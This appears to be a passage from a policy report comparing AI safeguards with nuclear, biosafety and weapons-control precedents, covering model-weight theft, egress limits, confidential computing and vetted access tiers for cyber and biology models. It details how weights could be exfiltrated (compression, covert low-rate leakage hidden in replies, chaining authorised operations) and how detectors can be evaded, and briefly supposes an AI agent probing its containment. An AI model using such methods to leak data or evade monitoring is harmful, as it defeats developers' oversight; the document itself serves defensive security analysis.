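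The comparison with weapon locks becomes much weaker once the model is deployed. Armed forces hope never to receive the order to unlock a weapon, so its lock can be slow and demanding to open. A deployed model has to answer questions all day, and the hardware must unlock the weights to answer even the harmless ones. The lock can be used to check which machine is running the model, but not whether the person asking is honest.

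Checks must also be more reliable when they are used more often. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day and its checks make one wrong decision per 100,000 requests. That error rate is excellent for a system that has to interpret ordinary language, but it produces 100 wrong decisions a day. A weapon's lock with the same error rate, tried once a year, would fail on average once in 100,000 years. Attackers also learn from their attempts. A warhead can disable itself after a few wrong codes, but an AI service cannot shut down whenever a customer sends a suspicious request. It can suspend that customer, who may then open another account.

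A developer would find it hard to lock only the dangerous function and leave the rest of the model open. Exploit-writing is not a separate component, and it draws on the same knowledge of software as ordinary debugging. To restrict it, the developer therefore has to judge what the user wants and who the user is.

The history of permissive action links also bears on whether rivals could share such a lock. Ding (2024), whose study is included in Hatz's review, examined cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the parties both mattered. Sharing more complex technologies requires close technical cooperation, during which each side risks exposing sensitive information about its own systems. Ding applies this finding to proposals for "Permissive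 Action Links for AI". A hardware lock for model weights would probably be one of the harder technologies to share, because engineers would need to understand the chips and software on which the other side runs its models.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats American cooperation with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapon locks as a precedent for making a competitor safer out of self-interest, but warns that technical help could also advance China's AI capabilities. It suggests that the two countries might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting. That seems sensible, although it means giving up cooperation on technical controls, the part of the precedent that directly prevented unauthorized use.

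### Accounting for nuclear material

A plant that handles plutonium keeps accounts of it much as a bank keeps accounts of cash. At the end of each period, staff measure what is there and compare it with what the records predict:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If staff measure only 109 kg, they have to explain the missing kilogram. It may be a measurement error or residue in a pipe, but it could also be theft.

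Material accounting has limits even for plutonium. The IAEA treats about 8 kg as the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times that amount. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and visits.

Nuclear material accounting can detect theft only because stolen plutonium goes missing from the plant's inventory. A person who steals model weights copies them and leaves the original file intact. If the developer checked the file afterward, the "material unaccounted for" would be zero.

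Some researchers would therefore count chips instead, because chips are physical and only a few companies make the advanced ones. Hatz reports that Baker, who studied nuclear arms control, thinks verification for AI could become manageable if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the technical methods early. Sastry and colleagues, whom she also reviews, favour controls on computing hardware but note two weaknesses in the comparison with uranium. Chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A chip register might show who could train a large model, but not whether someone had copied one.

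For model weights, the closest equivalent to nuclear material accounting is a record of movements. The developer keeps a list of every authorised copy, records each time a program reads one, and measures how much data leaves the machines that store them. This could reveal a theft in progress. If a thief copies the weights by a route that nobody measures, a later inventory will not reveal the loss, though it might if plutonium were stolen.

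Digital objects are in one respect easier to account for than physical materials. A short cryptographic fingerprint can show whether two files are identical, with practically no measurement error. An inspector could use it to confirm that a server holds exactly the model its owner declared. But the fingerprint doesn't show what the model can do, and a little more training changes the fingerprint but leaves most of the model's abilities intact.

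Fujimoto and Benz illustrate the gap with a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks hope to build one, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these researchers' methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

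### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Laboratories that handle microbes choose one of four biosafety levels based on how easily the microbe infects people, how ill it makes them, whether a treatment exists and the planned work. At level 1, staff can use an open bench. Level 3 adds controlled airflow and stricter entry rules for microbes that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, staff wear air-supplied suits or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

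The system is practical because scientists usually know how dangerous a familiar microbe is before they start work, and because the microbe can leave the laboratory only by physical routes, such as air, waste or an infected worker. An AI model's hazards are less certain. Its developer has to discover its abilities by testing, and they can change after the tests. Chan and colleagues describe how software that lets a model plan and use tools can make it more capable than it is alone. A level that suits the model in a chat window may therefore be too low for the hospital's agent. Unlike a microbe, an AI agent might also search for flaws in its containment.

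Biological safeguards also differ in purpose. Biosafety mainly concerns accidents and biosecurity concerns deliberate misuse, while an AI developer has to deal with both. A biosafety level 4 laboratory tries to keep dangerous viruses inside and admits very few people, whereas an AI company lets customers use a high-risk tool by logging in.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels. More capable models would need stricter protection against theft and misuse, and Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In a 2024 revision, it used the levels mainly for sets of safeguards and wrote separate capability thresholds to determine when each set applied. This brought the scheme closer to the biosafety system, in which the levels describe laboratories and practices, and separate risk groups classify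 the microbes.

Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025. According to Mitch and colleagues, it explained that it could not rule out that its latest Claude model might help someone develop biological weapons. A laboratory generally knows that it has Ebola, whereas Anthropic had to choose a level while still unsure how dangerous its model was. Taking the stricter level under that uncertainty was a reasonable adaptation.

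Anthropic later rewrote the policy as version 3.0, in force since February 2026, and built it around safety roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a laboratory moved Ebola to an open bench because a rival was about to publish, its regulator would stop the work. Anthropic borrowed the graded levels, but no outside body had that power over it, so it could loosen its own commitment under competitive pressure.

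### Registration, vetting and physical bottlenecks

The US Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold certain dangerous microbes and toxins. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI systems internally, describes how it works. A laboratory must register before it may possess or use a listed agent. To register, it must submit a biosafety plan and a security plan that covers physical security, inventory control and information systems. The programme also requires government background checks on people who will have access, and advance approval for transfers between laboratories.

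Registration depends on there being few holders and on the government being able to identify them. The most capable closed models still meet this condition fairly well, because a handful of companies hold the weights in a limited number of data centres. An AI version could require any company with a model above a set capability threshold to register, list its authorised copies, run background checks on staff who can access the weights, and obtain approval before sending the weights elsewhere. Customers would need a different system. Vetting every user as a laboratory vets its virologists might be possible for an exploit development tool, but not for a general chatbot.

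The American rules apply to possession, so they cover even a laboratory that never sells anything. This matters for AI because developers often use new models internally before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered those months, when outsiders knew least about the model and thieves might already have wanted it.

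Open models are a much harder case. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools that the analysts classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The analysts found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility, so developers do not appear to have restricted access to the riskier tools more tightly. A government could register the original developers, but it could not find everyone who had downloaded a copy.

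Under American chemical rules, a manufacturer that wants to try out a new chemical on a limited market must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people who will receive it or come into contact with it. If the agency agrees, the trial has to stay within those limits. An AI developer could likewise cap the number of early users, as OpenAI planned to do by giving Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. The cap on people transfers well, but the cap on quantity does not, because ten kilograms of a chemical can contaminate only so much, while a single exploit can work on every machine with the same flaw.

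Biological AI tools still have a physical bottleneck. Someone who uses a model to design a dangerous DNA sequence must turn it into real molecules, often by ordering them from a company that can screen the order. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point for this reason. They also report a randomised study of 153 people in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. But in a 2026 study of digital biology tasks, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The difference suggests that physical work still holds people back, although newer models may narrow the gap. AI-designed sequences can also look unlike the known threats that screening companies search for.

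Cybersecurity tools have no equivalent bottleneck. A criminal who obtains the exploit that the hospital's agent writes can use it without ordering materials or building anything. A biological design tool can rely partly on safeguards in laboratories and DNA companies, but a tool that attacks software needs almost all of its protection before the output leaves the system.

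## How are a model's weights protected from theft?

The identity checks, classifier, logs and stop mechanism run outside the model, so a thief who copies the weights can use the model without them. Only the model's trained refusals are copied with the weights, and the thief can remove those with further training. If the developer later fixes a flaw in its safeguards, the stolen copy won't receive the fix.

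Running a stolen model costs very little compared with training one. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. By 2024, at least one model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly while among the most capable of the time.

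### RAND's five security levels

The RAND study introduced a scale of five security levels that later work on weight theft has adopted. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack method. It then assigned each security control to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the method that the control blocks. Each level also includes the controls of the levels below it.

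| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Basic encryption, access control, a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Storage on servers only, hardware security keys, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central stores, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
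| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A fully isolated network or sealed special-purpose devices, armed guards, eight independent layers |

A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. The number of layers rises steeply because states have large stocks of zero-day exploits, any of which might defeat a layer without warning.

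RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Evidence is unlikely to settle this soon, because most successful state attacks never become public. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates, and RAND offers them as a rough guide, not a compliance standard.

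### Few copies, and two people to open them

A thief needs only the worst-defended copy of the weights. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. At SL3, the developer moves the weights into a few central stores, and staff can no longer make copies for convenience.

Staff then work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. This software needs careful design, because even a function that returns a single weight could expose the whole model if a program called it a trillion times. RAND suggests that researchers who need more freedom either run any code they like on a server with a tight cap on its output, or work in a sealed room with no network, where no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would admit at most 100 people to the server and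 50 to the room, and let only 20 make copies. These rules would hinder researchers, because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights.

Anthropic described its system for approving access to model weights in a May 2025 report on the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it activated that month. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person must authorise the request at the time, so someone who has taken over one employee's account still can't open the weights. The permission expires automatically. The system applies the two-person rule from nuclear security to a rare operation.

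An engineer who can edit the code that serves the model may not need permission to open the weights, because he can make the code send them out. RAND therefore requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass approval. At SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so an attacker with several stolen accounts cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Anthropic also requires additional reviews of some code changes, and uses Claude to help review routine ones. That saves time on unimportant files, but people should review the code that guards the weights, since a malicious change that the model misses could let someone steal them.

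### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Encryption protects a stored file, but the weights have to be decrypted before a processor can compute with them. On an ordinary server, an intruder who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by giving the processor a protected area that the operating system cannot read. Remote attestation lets the developer check from a distance that a machine has such an area and is running the right software in it. A typical system works like this:

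1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that never leaves the chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with its key.
3. The developer's key server checks the signature, which shows that a genuine chip produced the report, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If both checks succeed, the key server sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only this protected area can read it.
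5. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and lets out only the model's answers.

A thief who copies the server's disk gets an encrypted file. If the thief alters the software first, its fingerprint changes and the key server does not send the key.

But attestation shows only which software is running, and approved software can have flaws. RAND wants the protected area to run only signed, audited code that cannot output the weights or their key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder problem, in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. Current systems have no mechanism to prevent this. One possible remedy is to allow only a few large, fixed operations that engineers have verified cannot leak the weights, whether run alone or together.

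The hardware also has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to stop. The exclusion of physical attacks matters most if the hospital runs the model in its own building, where the chips have to protect the weights from people with physical access to them. It matters less in the developer's own guarded data centre. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so a developer that wants them by the end of the decade has to ask now.

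### Egress limits and the arithmetic of theft

An egress limit restricts how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It can work even against a thief who has defeated every other control. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of text compression, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it, whatever method they used.

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress controls, which limit the flow of data out of its systems, with its ASL-3 protections. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. To develop the controls, the company had to learn how data left its systems, and this had already helped it detect attacks.

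Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes:

*1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits*

At 1 gigabit per second, copying the file out takes about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days, which gives the security team more than two weeks to notice.

This calculation assumes that the thief copies all the weights, uncompressed, over one connection and uses its full capacity without a break. It also assumes that the limit covers every way out, including physically carrying out a disk.

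The assumption about size is the weakest. Models still perform decently with four bits per weight instead of sixteen, so a thief can discard three-quarters of the data. Many models also consist partly of specialised sections called experts, and a fraction of these experts might provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines defences such as making weights harder to compress and adding forensic watermarks, which could help identify a stolen copy but would not stop anyone from running it.

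| What the thief takes | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file, 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 5 years |
| Four bits per weight, 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 15 months |
| A tenth of the full size, 200 GB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 6 months |

The last column is for a thief who uses only 1% of a 10-megabit connection so that his traffic doesn't stand out. Five years is probably too long, because the model would be outdated before he had all of it. A state could realistically plan for six months, since RAND observes that most advanced attackers stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A limit based on the full file size would therefore overstate how well the weights are protected.

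Legitimate traffic makes it hard to set the limit much lower. If a service sends ten million replies a day, each about 500 words or 3 kilobytes, 30 GB leaves the data centre every day. RAND suggests an SL4 limit of perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 100 GB for this model. The service would use up that annual allowance in less than four days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Judging by these figures, the first group may be right about a research server and the second about a popular chatbot.

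Text compresses much better than weights, so a developer can shrink the replies and lower the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes keeping the most capable model behind a very tight limit, where it only answers short questions from a weaker model outside. The weaker model then writes the full reply. This might suit a request for advice, but an exploit may contain too much detail to fit within the limit.

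### Theft hidden in the replies

A thief who controls the server can also hide stolen data in ordinary replies. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and a tampered server could use those choices to encode pieces of the weights. An accomplice would receive the replies as a customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines limits on outgoing data with checks on whether the replies are what the model should have produced. It also recommends verifying customers' identities and requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request, so that a compromised server cannot send data unprompted.

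*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a detection method that updates its evidence after every reply while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. On four models, it quickly caught attackers who did not know the random seed the server used to choose words. Some attackers who knew the seed escaped detection for 250 replies by leaking only a few hundredths of a bit per token. They might still be caught over a million replies, since the evidence keeps accumulating.

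At 0.03 bits per token, the busy service above would leak about 26 MB a day, and even the 200 GB version of the model would take about 21 years to leak. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 8,500 tokens, or roughly a dozen replies, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key. An egress limit therefore cannot replace the hardware that keeps the key away from the server's ordinary software.

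### How close developers are to the highest level

Anthropic's 2025 report is unusually specific about the attackers its safeguards should stop, who include criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and basic insiders. The company excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target it, so the standard roughly resembles RAND's SL3. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls and said 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the 5% that RAND recommends at that level. It was also still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways around them. These are the company's own statements from May 2025, before any developer had designated a model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced stronger weight protection and encryption in August 2026, shortly before it gave Astra that designation.

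A model that can break into hardened systems is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, which suggests it needs protection at SL4 or SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse the result. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

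The draft places the weights in enclaves, each within a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave, and anything larger than the cap allows must travel on encrypted disks. This restriction could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open question. The cap protects the weights only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

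The hospital could not use a model inside this network, because the draft covers training and internal use and forbids external connections. RAND had hoped that developers could serve customers at SL5 from sealed devices that run the model but cannot output its weights, though it knew of no such device. Without one, a developer cannot both sell access to its most dangerous model and give that model the strongest protection anyone has designed, and better management alone won't change that.

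RAND and the Task Force expect that private companies may need government help to reach SL5. IFP's policy proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach that level. That seems reasonable if the attackers are foreign states, because few companies know as much as a state does about how such operations work.

### What transfers from cryptographic keys and state secrets

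The sealed devices RAND describes are based on hardware security modules, which protect secret keys such as those used to authenticate websites. A module signs messages with its key but never reveals it. Using a secret without revealing it also works well for model weights, and confidential computing takes the same approach.

The difficulty is the size of the weights and how often they are used. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, so a small device can store it and do all the calculations that use it. Our example model is more than 60 billion times larger. Its weights have to be spread over many chips that constantly exchange data, and the chips use them again for every customer request. Someone might read the weights at any of these chips or connections. Engineers would also have to decide how to move weights between devices and how to allow further training without letting the results reveal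 the weights.

Weights are harder to steal than keys in one respect, because they are so much larger. A dishonest employee can memorise a key or write it on his hand, but no one can carry out a trillion numbers that way. Egress limits therefore help protect weights, although they are almost useless for keys.

Government rules for classified data require guarded rooms, bans on personal devices, shielding against leaked radio signals and networks with no outside connection. These measures transfer with little change to a data centre used for training, but they fit a commercial service badly because, unlike a classified system, it has to answer millions of strangers. The Task Force's draft borrows from these rules but weakens one part, by having the company's own security chief or site manager certify the facility. An outside inspector would have less reason to overlook a problem that was delaying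 a product. Even the original rules have failed, as both the NSA and the CIA have lost secret hacking tools.

Protecting the weights also does not stop a rival from stealing the knowledge needed to train a similar model. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress, notes that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a developer cannot secure them in one place. A thief who takes only these insights must still pay to train a model, which most criminals cannot afford but a rich state can.

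### Openly released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, none of these controls can keep them from criminals, who can download them from a public website. RAND says there is then no longer any value in securing particular copies. Anthropic's deployment standard requires tests showing that attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. The company says these tests might be difficult or impossible to pass for a model with released weights, because users can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

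A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an open model after release can stop hosting the file, but it can't retrieve the copies. It therefore has to test for such abilities before release and allow for what other people might add through further training. A hospital that downloads the model can still check the file's fingerprint to make sure nobody has altered it, and limit what its own agent may do. Those steps protect the hospital from its own copy, but not from a criminal who uses another copy.

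## Who may use the dangerous functions, and how is misuse caught?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can decide what the model will do for each customer. This allows tiered access, in which users get different functions of the same model depending on their verified identity and purpose. For example, a hospital's security team could get a working exploit against its own record system, while an anonymous account that sent the same request would not.

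### From structured access to access controls

Toby Shevlane, the lead author of the 2023 paper on extreme risks, had described the basis for this a year earlier and called it "structured access". Until then, the debate had mostly been about which code and models researchers should publish. Shevlane proposed that people use a model through a cloud service, where the developer could restrict what they did with it and prevent them from modifying it to remove the restrictions. The developer can then treat users differently, but still needs a way to decide who should get which answer.

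*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes getting information about a user's situation from a source that is harder to fake than the user's own words, such as the user's employer. The dilemma is that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A filter that judges only the text will therefore refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones, wherever the developer draws the line. Many filters do consider the user's situation, but they rely on the user's own description of it, and anyone can claim to work for a hospital.

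The proposed system works in four steps:

1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the verification that each one requires.
2. The model starts to answer a request, and a classifier assigns the output to a category.
3. The system checks whether the user has the verification for that category.
4. If so, the model finishes its answer. If not, the system stops it and tells the user which verification is missing.

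A first version would have only two categories. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity beyond the most basic textbooks would require an organisational email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the organisation. If the classifier was unsure about an output, the model would continue, but the system would keep a fuller log for later review. The system would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

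Wybitul classifies the model's output because a harmless-looking question can have a dangerous answer. A separate filter can already do this, but a small, fast one may miss dangerous content that the larger model could recognize. Wybitul therefore suggests building the classifier into the model using a method called gradient routing. During training, examples from a risky field would change only one small module, and the model would learn to open a gate to that module whenever an answer required knowledge of that field. The system would check the user's credentials each time the gate opened.

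This design is attractive because the model could not use its knowledge of virology without triggering the check, but it works only if training confines that knowledge to the module. Researchers had shown promising results only in smaller models, and Wybitul presents the design as theory, without an experiment. The title is therefore a stronger claim than the paper supports. The proposal also offers little more than an audit log against a verified user who lies about her purpose.

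### OpenAI's Daybreak and the restricted release of Astra

OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity customers began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

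An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, verify his identity and use a physical security key. His account then stops accepting passwords and texted codes. Organisations may have to describe their security work and how they plan to use the models. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve security for others. Signing a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Only approved organisations can use Red, with a few exceptions.

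Approval takes effect only when an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. Customers may use it only for internal work, on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell it or build it into a product. At the hospital, the five analysts could have Daybreak while the rest of the staff used the ordinary model. An intruder who took over a receptionist's account would then get only the ordinary model.

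Blue seems to let defenders prove that a flaw is real, while Red also lets them build a more complete attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits from 5% to 90%. Blue made almost no difference on a separate set of more advanced requests, which included combining several exploits into one attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of these requests by default and 2% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red customers, responded to 95%.

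By November 2026, OpenAI was relaxing Astra's refusals only for Red customers, though it said it was working on extending this to Blue. A hospital with Blue approval could use Astra with its standard safeguards, but would have to switch to a less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol, for help with most exploits. These rules are stricter than Astra's system card suggests, since the card reports that Blue raised the model's completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%.

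On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, to selected Red customers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to help develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to maintainers with proposed fixes. The article cautions that independent verification is limited.

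These results show what the model can do for OpenAI's own staff. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) adds that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. To judge the vetting, we would also need to know how many applicants OpenAI rejected and how many approved customers later misused their access.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic began with a much shorter list of customers, giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reports that these were of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic added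 about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June. The count comes from Anthropic and its partners. It is good evidence that restricted access can still help defenders, but it does not show how many of the flaws anyone has fixed.

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable is open to paying customers and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos lacks some of those safeguards and is only for vetted organisations. When a request to Fable falls into a sensitive area, a less capable Opus model answers instead, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). An honest user who triggers the safeguard by mistake may then still get a useful answer instead of a refusal, and anyone attempting misuse gets at most what the weaker model can and will provide.

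On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three access tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* describes who qualifies. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults with verified identity and a security key | Fewer refusals for defensive work on several general models, but not on Astra |
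| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Specialised models, fewer refusals on Astra, authorised penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Companies, universities, public bodies, hospitals, small teams, open-source maintainers, researchers who have reported flaws before | Incident response, malware analysis, checks on whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Penetration tests and simulated attacks on systems the customer may test |
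| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A small group that tests systems on which lives or markets depend | Work on systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |

The hospital could apply for Defense Access and might get an answer within days. If it also wanted to simulate an attack on itself, it would need Red Team Access. Reviewing that application can take weeks, but the hospital could use Defense Access in the meantime. Anthropic and the US government together review applications for Specialized Access.

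Anthropic tested two of the tiers on Opus 5.5 with 50 attempts at offensive tasks. Defense Access blocked 46 of them at some point. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34. The other 16 most likely failed because they were beyond the model's ability. ENTER.CO points out that Anthropic ran this test itself. The results suggest that once a customer has Red Team Access, protection against misuse depends heavily on the original vetting and on later monitoring. Red Team Access still blocks some actions, including deploying ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

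Anthropic generally requires customers in the programme to let it keep their data so it can look for abuse. This can discourage the defenders the programme is meant for. CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, limited its Mythos experiments to small datasets because it did not want to expose government data on an outside company's servers. Anthropic is preparing a service that would let eligible customers store the data themselves, but a developer that cannot see the data will find it harder to recognise misuse.

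Vetted users can still use a model for attacks. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. A developer's list of approved users therefore partly reflects its view of who may legitimately attack whom.

### Managed access to biological tools

OpenAI has a separate programme for biology, which gives vetted organisations answers that its models normally withhold because the information could help with both medicine and weapons. OpenAI checks each institution, reviews the planned use, continues to monitor the work, and blocks the highest-risk help even for approved users. Anthropic similarly offers Mythos to vetted life-science researchers. These programmes resemble the Select Agent Program for dangerous microbes, except that a company makes the decisions and no law requires the checks.

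Credentials offer limited reassurance in biology, because the training that helps an applicant get approval may also help a dishonest applicant misuse the model. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They also warn that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. Checking an applicant's institution makes impersonation harder but does little to stop a real virologist with bad intentions.

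Access rules also have to cover the software around a biological model. Chan and colleagues report that this software can let users get help that the model alone would refuse to give. Many specialised tools are open-source, so no hosted programme can control them.

### Cobalt Strike, a licensed attack tool

Software companies faced the problem of selling attack tools to defenders long before AI. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that penetration testers use to imitate an intruder who has already entered a network. It lets them control compromised machines remotely and see whether the defenders notice. Fortra, which sells it, vets buyers before granting a licence.

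Many criminals never applied for a licence, because they could get cracked copies of older versions. Microsoft linked ransomware groups that used such copies to more than 68 attacks on health-care organisations in over 19 countries. In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organisations, obtained a US court order that let them disrupt the servers behind the illicit copies. In June 2024, Europol and police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, which had taken down 593 of them by the end of that week. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years.

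An 80% fall is impressive, but the figure comes from the vendor and covers only observable copies. Some criminals may have switched to other tools. The campaign also began more than ten years after the product went on sale, and relied on courts, police and hosting companies in many countries.

A hosted AI model has a clear advantage over Cobalt Strike as long as nobody steals the weights, because customers never receive a copy they could crack. The developer can watch how they use the model and close an account within minutes. However, a criminal with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike still has to know how to run an intrusion, whereas an AI agent might do much of that work.

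### Refusals, classifiers and reviews

Tiered access cannot stop all misuse, because some dishonest people will pass the checks and others will try to get dangerous help from the ordinary version. Developers therefore add safeguards based on what users do. The first of these in Astra is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI can also make Astra more cautious with an account it considers high-risk, so that the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it would do for other customers.

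Separate classifiers also monitor the conversation. A fast one checks whether each message is about biology or cybersecurity. It passes relevant material to a slower model, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. This saves money because most conversations never need the slower check.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. If the pattern of activations suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text and runs another check to determine whether to continue. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the patterns differ. In biology, it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

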